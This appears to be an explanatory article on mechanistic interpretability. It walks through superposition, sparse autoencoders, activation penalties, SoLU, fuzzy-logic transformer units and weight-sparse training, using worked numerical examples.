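# Training neural networks for separated features and sparse circuits

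## Why concepts get mixed inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, without anyone writing its rules. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it has learned, until its outputs match the training data well. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the weights what procedure the network carries out. Ideally, a researcher could identify which concept a part of the network handles and change how the network treats that concept by changing that part. This fails in most networks because a single part handles several unrelated concepts, each of which is spread across many parts.

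Researchers can try to separate a network's concepts after training, or they can change the training so that the concepts stay separate. Training for separated features and sparse circuits takes the second approach, by adding penalties, limiting connections, or fixing in advance where in the network a concept goes.

### The parts of a transformer

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the total. In the examples below, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with every input.

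Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token. Pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. Interpretability researchers often use this loss as their measure of capability.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a series of layers that update a running sum called the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, performs a computation on what it read, and adds the result back to the stream. Each coordinate of the stream is called a residual channel.

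The heads in an attention layer move information from one token's stream to another's. Each head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each token so far, and copies over a value vector from the tokens where the two match well. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each token separately. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. So halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers of neurons have written into the same stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has channels.

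### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "inside a quoted string". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern of values across neurons or channels that grows stronger as the property does. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron that responds to only one concept. Such a neuron is called monosemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found some very clean examples in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, including neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle.

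Olah and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it as much as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that one neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists further cases, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Researchers still disagree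 about how badly concepts are mixed in the neurons of ordinary models.

A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes are single neurons or channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Mixing concepts obscures circuits more than it obscures single neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, and nobody can consider them individually.

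Researchers test whether a unit matters by fixing its activation at zero (zero ablation) or at its average over many inputs (mean ablation) and measuring how the output changes. A circuit is faithful if it works the way the full model does, which requires more than giving the same answers on the test prompts.

### Three features in two dimensions

One of InceptionV1's middle layers has a neuron that detects cars, from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing cannot come from difficulty in telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

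Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, then built a model small enough to understand completely. It squeezes a list of features *x* into a shorter vector, *h* = *Wx*, and tries to recover the list with *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). Take three equally important features and two dimensions. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

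*w₁* = (1, 0), *w₂* = (−0.5, 0.87), *w₃* = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of the active features. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow and applying the ReLU. The bias can stay at zero here.

| Active features | Stored point | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
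| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is perfect because the two inactive features each read −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. With two active, each reads 0.5 when it should read 1. With three active, they cancel out and all read 0. Without the ReLU, the −0.5 readings would be errors whenever a feature was active, and the linear version of the toy model never stores more features than it has dimensions.

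Whether the triangle is better therefore depends on how often features are on together. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, then exactly two are on with probability 3*p*²(1−*p*), which gives a squared error of 0.5, and all three are on with probability *p*³, which gives an error of 3. The triangle's expected error is therefore 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative, which gives features 1 and 2 an axis each and always guesses the average for feature 3, has an expected error of *p*(1−*p*). The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. At *p* = 0.5, the triangle's error is more than twice the alternative's. At *p* = 0.01, it is about 65 times smaller, at 0.00015 against 0.0099.

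Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of switch in models they trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model learned the two most important and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Language has many features much rarer than that, since hardly any token has to do with a given person or place. Large models can also fit far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same two conditions for superposition, that features are sparse and that the network can tolerate some interference, and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may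 need directions with less interference.

The triangle makes the stored vector hard to read and edit at any value of *p*. The vector's first coordinate equals 1 when feature 1 is on and −0.5 when either of the others is on, so it is polysemantic, and you can't tell from a value of −0.5 which of the two is present. Setting this coordinate to zero deletes feature 1, because the coordinate lies exactly along feature 1's arrow, but it also weakens the other two features. When feature 2 is on, the stored point moves from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and feature 2 reads 0.75 instead of 1. Feature 3 loses a quarter of its strength in the same way. Because the three arrows add up to zero, any linear edit that leaves features 2 and 3 unchanged also leaves feature 1 unchanged.

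### Why ordinary training does not line concepts up with neurons

Ordinary training scores only a model's predictions. In the toy model, the readings depend only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so rotating the whole triangle by 17 degrees leaves every reading and the loss unchanged, although each coordinate now holds a different mixture. Similarly, rotating the residual stream, and the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Nothing in ordinary training therefore favours a residual channel that represents one concept.

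MLP neurons differ a little because the activation function acts on each one separately. This makes the neurons' own axes special (a "privileged basis") and makes features more likely to line up with them. Features still get mixed if they are rare enough. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were always present, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was present one time in a thousand.

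Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. For example, if two perpendicular features in a two-dimensional space are rotated 45 degrees from the axes, both coordinates are polysemantic, although there is no superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or even from a training penalty that favours sparsity. Adding neurons may therefore not be enough to prevent polysemanticity.

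### Separating features afterwards or during training

In the triangle, the ReLU recovered three features from two numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same idea to a real model. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *fᵢ*, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction *dᵢ* per feature, each in proportion to *fᵢ*. Training minimises

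‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term measures how badly the rebuilding went. The right-hand term grows with the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and λ sets the balance.

Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, training SAEs with up to 34 million features on the residual stream at its middle layer. An average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also say that they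 lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

An SAE leaves the original model unchanged, so the model keeps all its capability. But the features belong to the SAE's description and are not parts of the model, and the model's own weights do not connect them cleanly. The triangle has this problem too. Ideally, the weights from stored features to recovered features would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 otherwise, but they are actually 1 and −0.5. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suspect that such unwanted weights are the main obstacle to reading circuits across a whole model. Even with the right features, many of the connections between them are noise, some of it as large as the real connections. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to give its claims low confidence.

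Training a network not to mix its features would avoid the need to separate them later. Elhage and colleagues easily removed superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty on the hidden activations, though this raised the loss. They also found that features switch abruptly between overlapping and having a dimension to themselves, which gave them some hope that every model has a regime without superposition. But they worried that removing superposition would hurt performance. In the triangle, separating the features means losing one or adding a third dimension. In a language model with a fixed number of neurons and an enormous number of rare features, they expected a large drop in performance. They also mention a middle course of changing the model just enough to make a later decomposition easier.

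### Three kinds of sparsity

Most ways of training for separation rely on sparsity, which can mean several things. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each read from 1,000 residual channels has a million input weights.

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. In a layer with 1,000 neurons and a million weights, 250 neurons might be nonzero for one token and a different 250 for the next, while all the weights stay nonzero. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero on every input. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the layer keeps 1,000 connections, an average of one per neuron. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, and a dense model is an ordinary model in which almost all weights are nonzero. Expert sparsity means that a mixture-of-experts model, which groups neurons into blocks, runs only a few blocks for each token. With ten blocks of 100 neurons and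 one block running, a token uses 100,000 weights, but the other 900,000 are still nonzero.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which about one weight in 1,000 and one activation in four were nonzero. They reasoned that limiting each neuron to a few connections makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. They class mixture-of-experts models as dense. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition because idle neurons no longer use computation, but the block structure doesn't prevent a neuron inside a block from mixing concepts.

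### Addressable and editable

Two practical tests determine how useful a separated feature is. A concept is addressable if a researcher can find it in the same known set of units or weights for every prompt. It is editable if changing those units changes only the intended behaviour, including on new inputs.

A concept can easily be addressable without being editable. Suppose that a model which writes Python code has a neuron A that equals 1 inside a quoted string and 0 everywhere else, on every prompt, so the concept has an address. Suppose also that a neuron B does the same, and that the model closes the string whenever A + B is above 0.5. Inside a string the sum is 2. Setting A to zero lowers it to 1, so the model still closes its strings. If B is removed, setting A to zero does stop the model from closing them. But if A also feeds the units that treat a hash sign inside a string as ordinary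 text rather than the start of a comment, the same edit breaks the model's handling of hash signs.

Real models show the same gap. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence of correlation cannot support a claim about intervention. They cite a case from Tan and colleagues (2024) involving a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. The probe was highly accurate, yet pushing the activations along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues tested separately whether the concept is present in the text when a feature fires and whether changing the feature changes the output in the expected way. Joshi and colleagues also cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024), where an ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test set but the circuit proved brittle once the inputs changed.

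## Penalties on activations, and how they fail

The most direct way to keep concepts apart is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes mixed activations more than separate ones. Researchers have tried this for at least a decade, first in image models and later in transformers. Training has repeatedly lowered the penalty without separating the concepts, and understanding how this happens makes later methods easier to follow.

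### Disentangled representations

Researchers working on image models once put much effort into learning disentangled representations from unlabelled images. A picture of a chair depends on a few underlying factors, such as the chair's size, its colour and the camera angle. Loosely, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate of the representation.

Most methods started from the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image *x* into a mean *μᵢ* and a standard deviation *σᵢ* for each coordinate of a short code *z*. Its decoder then rebuilds the image from a random sample of that code. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

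E[−log *p*(*x*|*z*)] + β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the image. The right-hand term, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*(*z*|*x*), is from a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a larger β limits how much information the code can carry.

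With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior *p*(*z*), each coordinate adds ½(*μᵢ*² + *σᵢ*² − 1 − ln *σᵢ*²) to the KL term. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 to the KL term, or 3.3 to the loss when β = 4, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. A coordinate that ignores the image and always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing. Since *p*(*z*) treats the coordinates as independent, researchers expected the KL penalty to make each useful coordinate follow a different factor.

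Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data without built-in assumptions. The reason is easiest to see with Gaussians. Suppose that size *s* and brightness *b* are independent standard Gaussians, so that a scatter plot of them is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

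*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2, *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2

The cloud looks the same. Both *u* and *v* have variance ½ + ½ = 1, their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, and they are independent. You could therefore describe the same images, with the same frequencies, as generated by size and brightness or by *u* and *v*. A method given only the images cannot determine which description is right. If it finds size and brightness, its code is completely mixed with respect to *u* and *v*, because changing *u* alone changes both coordinates.

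The theorem covers any independent factors that have a probability density. You can convert each factor to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the Gaussians, and convert back. The residual stream of a transformer has the same problem with rotation.

Success on real images is still possible. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right factors. But this success depends on whether the method's assumptions happen to suit the data, which researchers need some way to check.

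Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to look for disentanglement, covering six methods, seven data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels for the true factors. Settings chosen by their score on a different data set and metric matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

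They also found that most of the penalties acted on the wrong quantity. A stronger penalty generally made the random samples of the code less correlated, as intended. But researchers use the means as the representation, and for nearly all the methods the means became more correlated.

### Penalising activity directly

Sparsity is one assumption that can help choose between rotated descriptions. If few features are active at once, the correct axes are the ones on which most coordinates are zero. An L1 penalty encourages this sparsity by adding λ Σ |*aᵢ*| to the loss, where the *aᵢ* are activations. This approach comes from research on sparse coding that began in the 1990s. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace sparse autoencoders to the same research.

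A feature that sits on one neuron, (1, 0), has an L1 penalty of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but a penalty of 1.41. When two features are on together, however, rotation lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, because their sum then falls on one neuron. If each feature is on independently with probability *p*, the average penalty is 2*p* on separate neurons and √2(2*p* − *p*²) after rotation. Separate neurons therefore have the lower average penalty only when *p* is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Most features of language are on far less often than that, so the penalty is usually lower when each feature has its own neuron.

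The penalty doesn't favour one concept per neuron. A neuron that fires at strength 1 for cats on 1% of inputs and for cars on another 1% incurs an average penalty of 0.02. Two neurons that handle cats and cars separately incur the same total penalty. Only the prediction loss can separate the two concepts, and it will do so only if telling them apart improves prediction enough to justify a second neuron.

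A network can also reduce the L1 penalty without changing its output by halving an activation and doubling the weights that multiply it. The sparse autoencoder loss in the previous section prevents this by multiplying each activation by the length of its output direction. Even without this rescaling, the penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but also makes strong ones too small. If the best value of an activation *a* for prediction is *t* and the error is ½(*a* − *t*)², the penalty moves the optimum to *t* − λ, or to zero when *t* is less than λ.

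Top-k activation replaces the penalty with a hard limit. It keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero, so with *k* = 2 the vector (3, 0.4, 2, 0.1) becomes (3, 0, 2, 0). The surviving values keep their full size, and shrinking all activations by the same factor doesn't change which ones survive. But *k* is the same for every token, regardless of how many concepts the token involves. Neurons outside the top *k* also get no training signal on that token, so some may never become active. The limit also doesn't favor separate neurons for cats and cars over a shared one, because either arrangement uses one of the *k* places on a cat input and one on a car input.

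### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function instead of the loss. Transformers commonly used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is close to *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*). The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the sigmoid, which looks at one neuron at a time, with the softmax, which compares all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*)

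The softmax fractions add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron reduces the outputs of the others. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Spreading a feature over many neurons also weakens it, because each neuron gets a smaller fraction. A feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size on each neuron.

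In early experiments this made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. With this change, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

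To measure interpretability, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models, compared with about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the gain was smaller, from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the gain did not come from SoLU.

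The LayerNorm that restored performance also let mixed features return, because it enlarges the small outputs SoLU gives them. For example, in a layer of eight neurons, two features can have inputs of the same length. The first is on one neuron, with input 4, and SoLU reduces it to 3.5. The second is spread over four neurons, with input 2 on each, and SoLU reduces it to 0.44 on each, so its output vector is a quarter as long as the first's. LayerNorm then rescales both vectors to the same length. The spread feature now has the value 1 on its four neurons and −1 on the other four, and later layers can use it as easily as the first.

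The algebra makes the point more generally. The softmax's denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · exp(*x*))

The competition between neurons changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which the researchers inspected. It does not affect what later layers receive. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations.

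Their test used only each neuron's strongest firings, so it would have missed the hidden features. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the metric, because a neuron that responds to one concept when it fires strongly may respond to others when it fires weakly. By then they had moved on to the sparse autoencoders of *Towards monosemanticity*.

### Units for "A and B" and "A and not B"

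Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, returned to training-time penalties in a series of single-author preprints in 2026. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* introduced an MLP layer built from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. *Legible-by-Construction* did the same for the values that attention heads copy between tokens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* then developed a training objective for the two together.

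Each unit reads the residual stream *x* through two sets of weights and passes the results through the sigmoid σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

*A* = σ(*w_A* · *x*), *B* = σ(*w_B* · *x*)

From these two operands it computes two outputs:

"*A* and *B*" = *A* · *B*, "*A* and not *B*" = *A* · (1 − *B*)

Suppose that *A* detects the inside of a quoted string and *B* detects a hash sign. With *A* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.8, the output for a hash sign inside a string is 0.72, and the output for a string without a hash sign is 0.18. The layer has as many parameters as an ordinary one. Training can set the weights that carry the outputs back to the residual stream to any values, so the design restricts what a unit detects but not what its output adds to the stream.

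Bounded operands can still be unreadable, because an operand could equal 0.5 on every token. Oskin therefore uses two penalties on each operand value *v*. The sparsity penalty, proportional to |*v*|, pushes values towards 0. The crispness penalty, proportional to *v*(1 − *v*), is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards whichever of the two is nearer.

Oskin argues that the sparsity penalty works because the operands are bounded. With unbounded activations, a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking them and enlarging the output weights to compensate. The bound only partly prevents this, because an operand that switches between 0 and 0.1, with output weights ten times larger, has the same effect as one that switches between 0 and 1.

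### How the crispness penalty produces constants

When Oskin applied the crispness penalty to the MLP operands of a model built entirely from these units, most of those operands became constant at 0 or 1 whatever the text, and only 2% still worked as decisive detectors. The model also got worse. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 240, compared with 153 without the penalty on MLP operands. The share of working detectors among the attention operands fell from 27% to 20%, although the change directly affected only the MLP layers.

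Oskin explains the collapse with an identity that takes one line to derive. Let *v* have mean *μ* and variance var over many tokens. Since E[*v*²] = var + *μ*²,

E[*v*(1 − *v*)] = E[*v*] − E[*v*²] = *μ*(1 − *μ*) − var

He concludes that the penalty is "a variance-minimizer in disguise". But the variance has a minus sign in front of it. At a fixed mean, more variance makes the penalty smaller, so the penalty rewards variance. A unit can gain by becoming constant only if its mean also moves towards 0 or 1, as these examples show:

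| Unit | Mean | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 10% of tokens, 0.1 on the rest | 0.18 | 0.0576 | 0.09 |
| Always 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.1476 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 1 on 10% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |

The imperfect detector in the first row has a lower penalty than a constant with the same mean, but the constant at 0.01 has a penalty about a ninth as large as the detector's. The penalty doesn't favour constants as such, because a perfect detector would have a penalty of zero. But as Oskin also says, the penalty doesn't distinguish a perfect detector from a constant at 0 or 1, whose penalty is also zero.

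The penalty can switch off a unit that is still learning to detect its concept. Suppose the unit gives 0.4 when the concept is present and 0.2 when it is absent. Both values are below 0.5, so the penalty pushes both towards 0. Unless the prediction loss pushes the 0.4 upwards hard enough, the unit switches off before it becomes useful. It then has trouble recovering, because the slope of the sigmoid is *v*(1 − *v*), which is 0.25 at 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.01. The training signal that could revive the unit is therefore about 25 times weaker at 0.01 than at 0.5.

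### The variance floor

Oskin's remedy is a further penalty on any operand whose variance over a batch of text falls below a threshold τ:

λ · mean over operands of ReLU(1 − var/τ), with τ = 0.003

A constant operand receives the full penalty, and one with variance above 0.003 receives none. This remedy rules out constants whatever caused them, so it works whether or not the crispness penalty minimises variance. Oskin applies it from the first training step because dead units revive slowly. The share of working detectors rose from 2% to 25% in the MLP layers and from 20% to 45% in attention, and LAMBADA perplexity fell to 144.

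A perfect detector for a concept that occurs on 1% of tokens has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, well above the floor of 0.003, so it incurs no penalty. But the variance drops below the floor once a concept occurs on fewer than about one token in 330, and many concepts in language are much rarer. A perfect detector for a person relevant to one token in 10,000 would incur 97% of the full penalty. A unit that responded to forty such people would fire on 0.4% of tokens and incur no penalty. For rare concepts, the formula can therefore penalize separate detectors more than the mixed units that the method is meant to prevent, although whether this leads to mixing in trained models is an open question.

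A second change raised the MLP score much further. In earlier versions of the layer, up to half of the units had to be ordinary GELU neurons to keep training stable. Oskin instead gave each unit a gate α that blends its logical operation with a GELU neuron, and penalized use of the GELU part more heavily as training progressed. In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP operands and 50% of the attention operands counted as legible. Oskin reports that the model matched a conventional one in quality.

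Few units in that model became pure logical operations, though none became a pure GELU neuron. The average gate was 0.81, and only about 20% of units had a gate above 0.9. The 78% figure describes the operands *A* and *B*, so it doesn't measure how much of a unit's output comes from the GELU neuron blended into it.

### What the legibility scores measure

Oskin counts an operand as legible if it passes two tests on text held back from training. More than half of its values must lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, and its variance must be at least 0.003. Operands that pass only the first test are constants, which made up 11% of the MLP operands in the final model. Operands that fail the first test are "fuzzy".

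Neither test checks what the operand responds to. A unit that switched cleanly from 0 to 1 for both cats and cars would pass, and Oskin notes that superposition can make a crisp unit fire on unrelated tokens. The training penalty uses the same variance threshold of 0.003, so training directly optimizes part of the score. Since the conventional model has no bounded operands, the score cannot show whether the new model's units are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons.

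An operand can pass both tests without coming near 1. For example, one that is 0 on 90% of tokens and 0.35 on the rest passes with a variance of 0.011. Oskin's averages don't rule out such operands, because the typical crisp operand has a variance only three to five times the threshold and about 90% of values lie near 0 or 1. Because so many operands are close to the cutoff, a small drift in variance can change the count of crisp operands by tens of percentage points between checkpoints, so Oskin reports the count only at the end of training.

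Most of a layer's operands can also pass even though its outputs almost never fire. In each of layers 3 to 8, counting from 0, at least 82% of the MLP operands passed. Yet in layer 4, the products "*A* and *B*" and "*A* and not *B*" almost never exceeded Oskin's threshold for firing.

Oskin separately tested whether the MLP units had nameable effects. He projected each unit's output weights onto the vocabulary and checked whether the tokens it promoted most formed a recognisable category. Only 38.7% of the units passed. The share rose to 65.3% when he also allowed a learned correction for each layer, because the middle layers encode tokens along different directions from the final layer. About a third of the units had no nameable effect with or without the correction.

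Concepts also stayed spread across units. Removing any one "*A* and *B*" unit barely changed the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. This could mean that the layer holds many copies of the same few operations, or that each operation is distributed over many units. To distinguish these, Oskin removed all such units in a layer and added back an approximation of their combined output that used a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect, so that layer mostly repeats a few operations. In layers 9 and 10, he needed about 256 directions.

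Simple properties of tokens had their own units. For example, a single unit in layer 10 could identify newlines perfectly. But the more abstract concept of a boundary between clauses or sentences was spread over 21 units, and none of them could represent it alone. So the model is addressable for some of the concepts that are easiest to find in any network, but much less so for abstract ones.

These results come from one random seed of a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. There is no known independent replication, but in a follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) successfully trained a model with no GELU neurons from each of eight random seeds. He credits a new auxiliary loss that controls how closely each layer's contents align with the final prediction, but does not explain why it works.

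The follow-up also casts doubt on how much the logical units and the crispness penalty contribute. It uses a different legibility score, which measures how well a unit's input weights predict the tokens that activate it most strongly. Models with plain sigmoid neurons scored 67–71%, about twice the 34–38% of GELU models, and the logical units were no more legible than the sigmoid ones. Oskin attributes the gain to the sigmoid always rising with its input, whereas GELU falls over part of its range. He found the sigmoid models equivalent with and without the crispness penalty.

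In both the GELU and sigmoid families, three of the eight seeds trained badly, and those failed models had the highest legibility scores. The failed sigmoid models scored 73–79%, above every successful one, and the failed GELU models scored 41–49%. The early layers of the failed models also represented less variety than those of the successful models. Oskin therefore excludes poorly trained models before comparing legibility.

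## Limits and penalties on connections

Networks could lower the penalties on activations by rescaling their weights or by encoding features in small values, because nothing restricted the weights. Researchers have also tried restricting the weights. They can allow each neuron only a few connections, penalise connections between distant neurons or separate groups more heavily, or push neighbouring neurons towards similar weights. So far, a strict limit on the number of connections has separated concepts best.

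### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released their weight-sparse transformers in November 2025 and presented them at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they process up to 256 tokens at a time. The team trained them on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. This data includes 25 billion tokens of fairly ordinary code and 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code, which the researchers hoped would make clear circuits appear in small models.

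Each training step begins with an ordinary update from AdamW, a standard optimiser:

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε) − 0.1 · η · *w*

Here η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the weight's gradient (how the loss changes with that weight), and *v* is a running average of the gradient's square. The last term shrinks every weight slightly. The method then keeps a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For example, a matrix that connects 1,000 residual channels to 4,000 neurons has 4 million weights. Keeping 1 in every 1,000 leaves 4,000 weights, an average of one per neuron. As with top-k activation, shrinking all the weights doesn't help the model meet the limit.

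A weight at zero can return because AdamW still computes a gradient for it. Suppose only two weights in a row of four may be nonzero, and an update produces (0.81, −0.28, 0.05, −0.02). The method keeps 0.81 and −0.28 and resets the other two to zero. The third weight then starts the next step from zero instead of 0.05, and it returns only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the two kept weights. An earlier method by Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) instead keeps a copy of the dense weights in the background. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore different sets of connections more efficiently.

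Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and lower the limit on nonzero weights linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. With the shorter schedule, the model has half its weights a quarter of the way through training and about 2% at the 49% mark. The limit then falls by a further factor of about 20 by the halfway point. To compensate, they multiply the learning rate by 1/√L0, which grows about 32-fold as the share of nonzero weights falls from 100% to 0.1%.

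The models also limit activations. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, a top-k rule keeps the quarter of the values with the largest absolute values. The residual stream itself has no such limit.

LayerNorm would make these zeros nonzero because it subtracts the mean. For example, it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square and gives (2, 0, 0, 0). RMSNorm also can't restore hidden features here as LayerNorm did in the SoLU models, because a value of exactly zero stays zero when rescaled.

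### Keeping the training stable

A hard limit can permanently disable neurons. The gradient of a neuron's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights, and the gradient of its outgoing weights depends on its activation. If a neuron loses all its connections and its bias, both gradients are zero and training can't restore it. Gao and colleagues therefore avoid removing a weight when that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four weights. This rule can conflict with the limit. If the rule counts incoming weights, the 4,000 neurons in the example would need 16,000 weights, four times the number allowed.

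The rule for dead neurons raised the loss, and many neurons still died during training. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would use it again. They also suspect that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which would make randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic.

Their appendix reports what happened when they changed other parts of the method:

| Part of the method | Effect |
|---|---|
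| Clipping gradients to a root mean square of 1 | Essential for stable training |
| Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training | Critical for stability at high learning rates |
| Multiplying the learning rate by 1/√L0 | Gradual tightening brings no benefit without it |
| A dense table that predicts each token from the one before | Lowers the loss |
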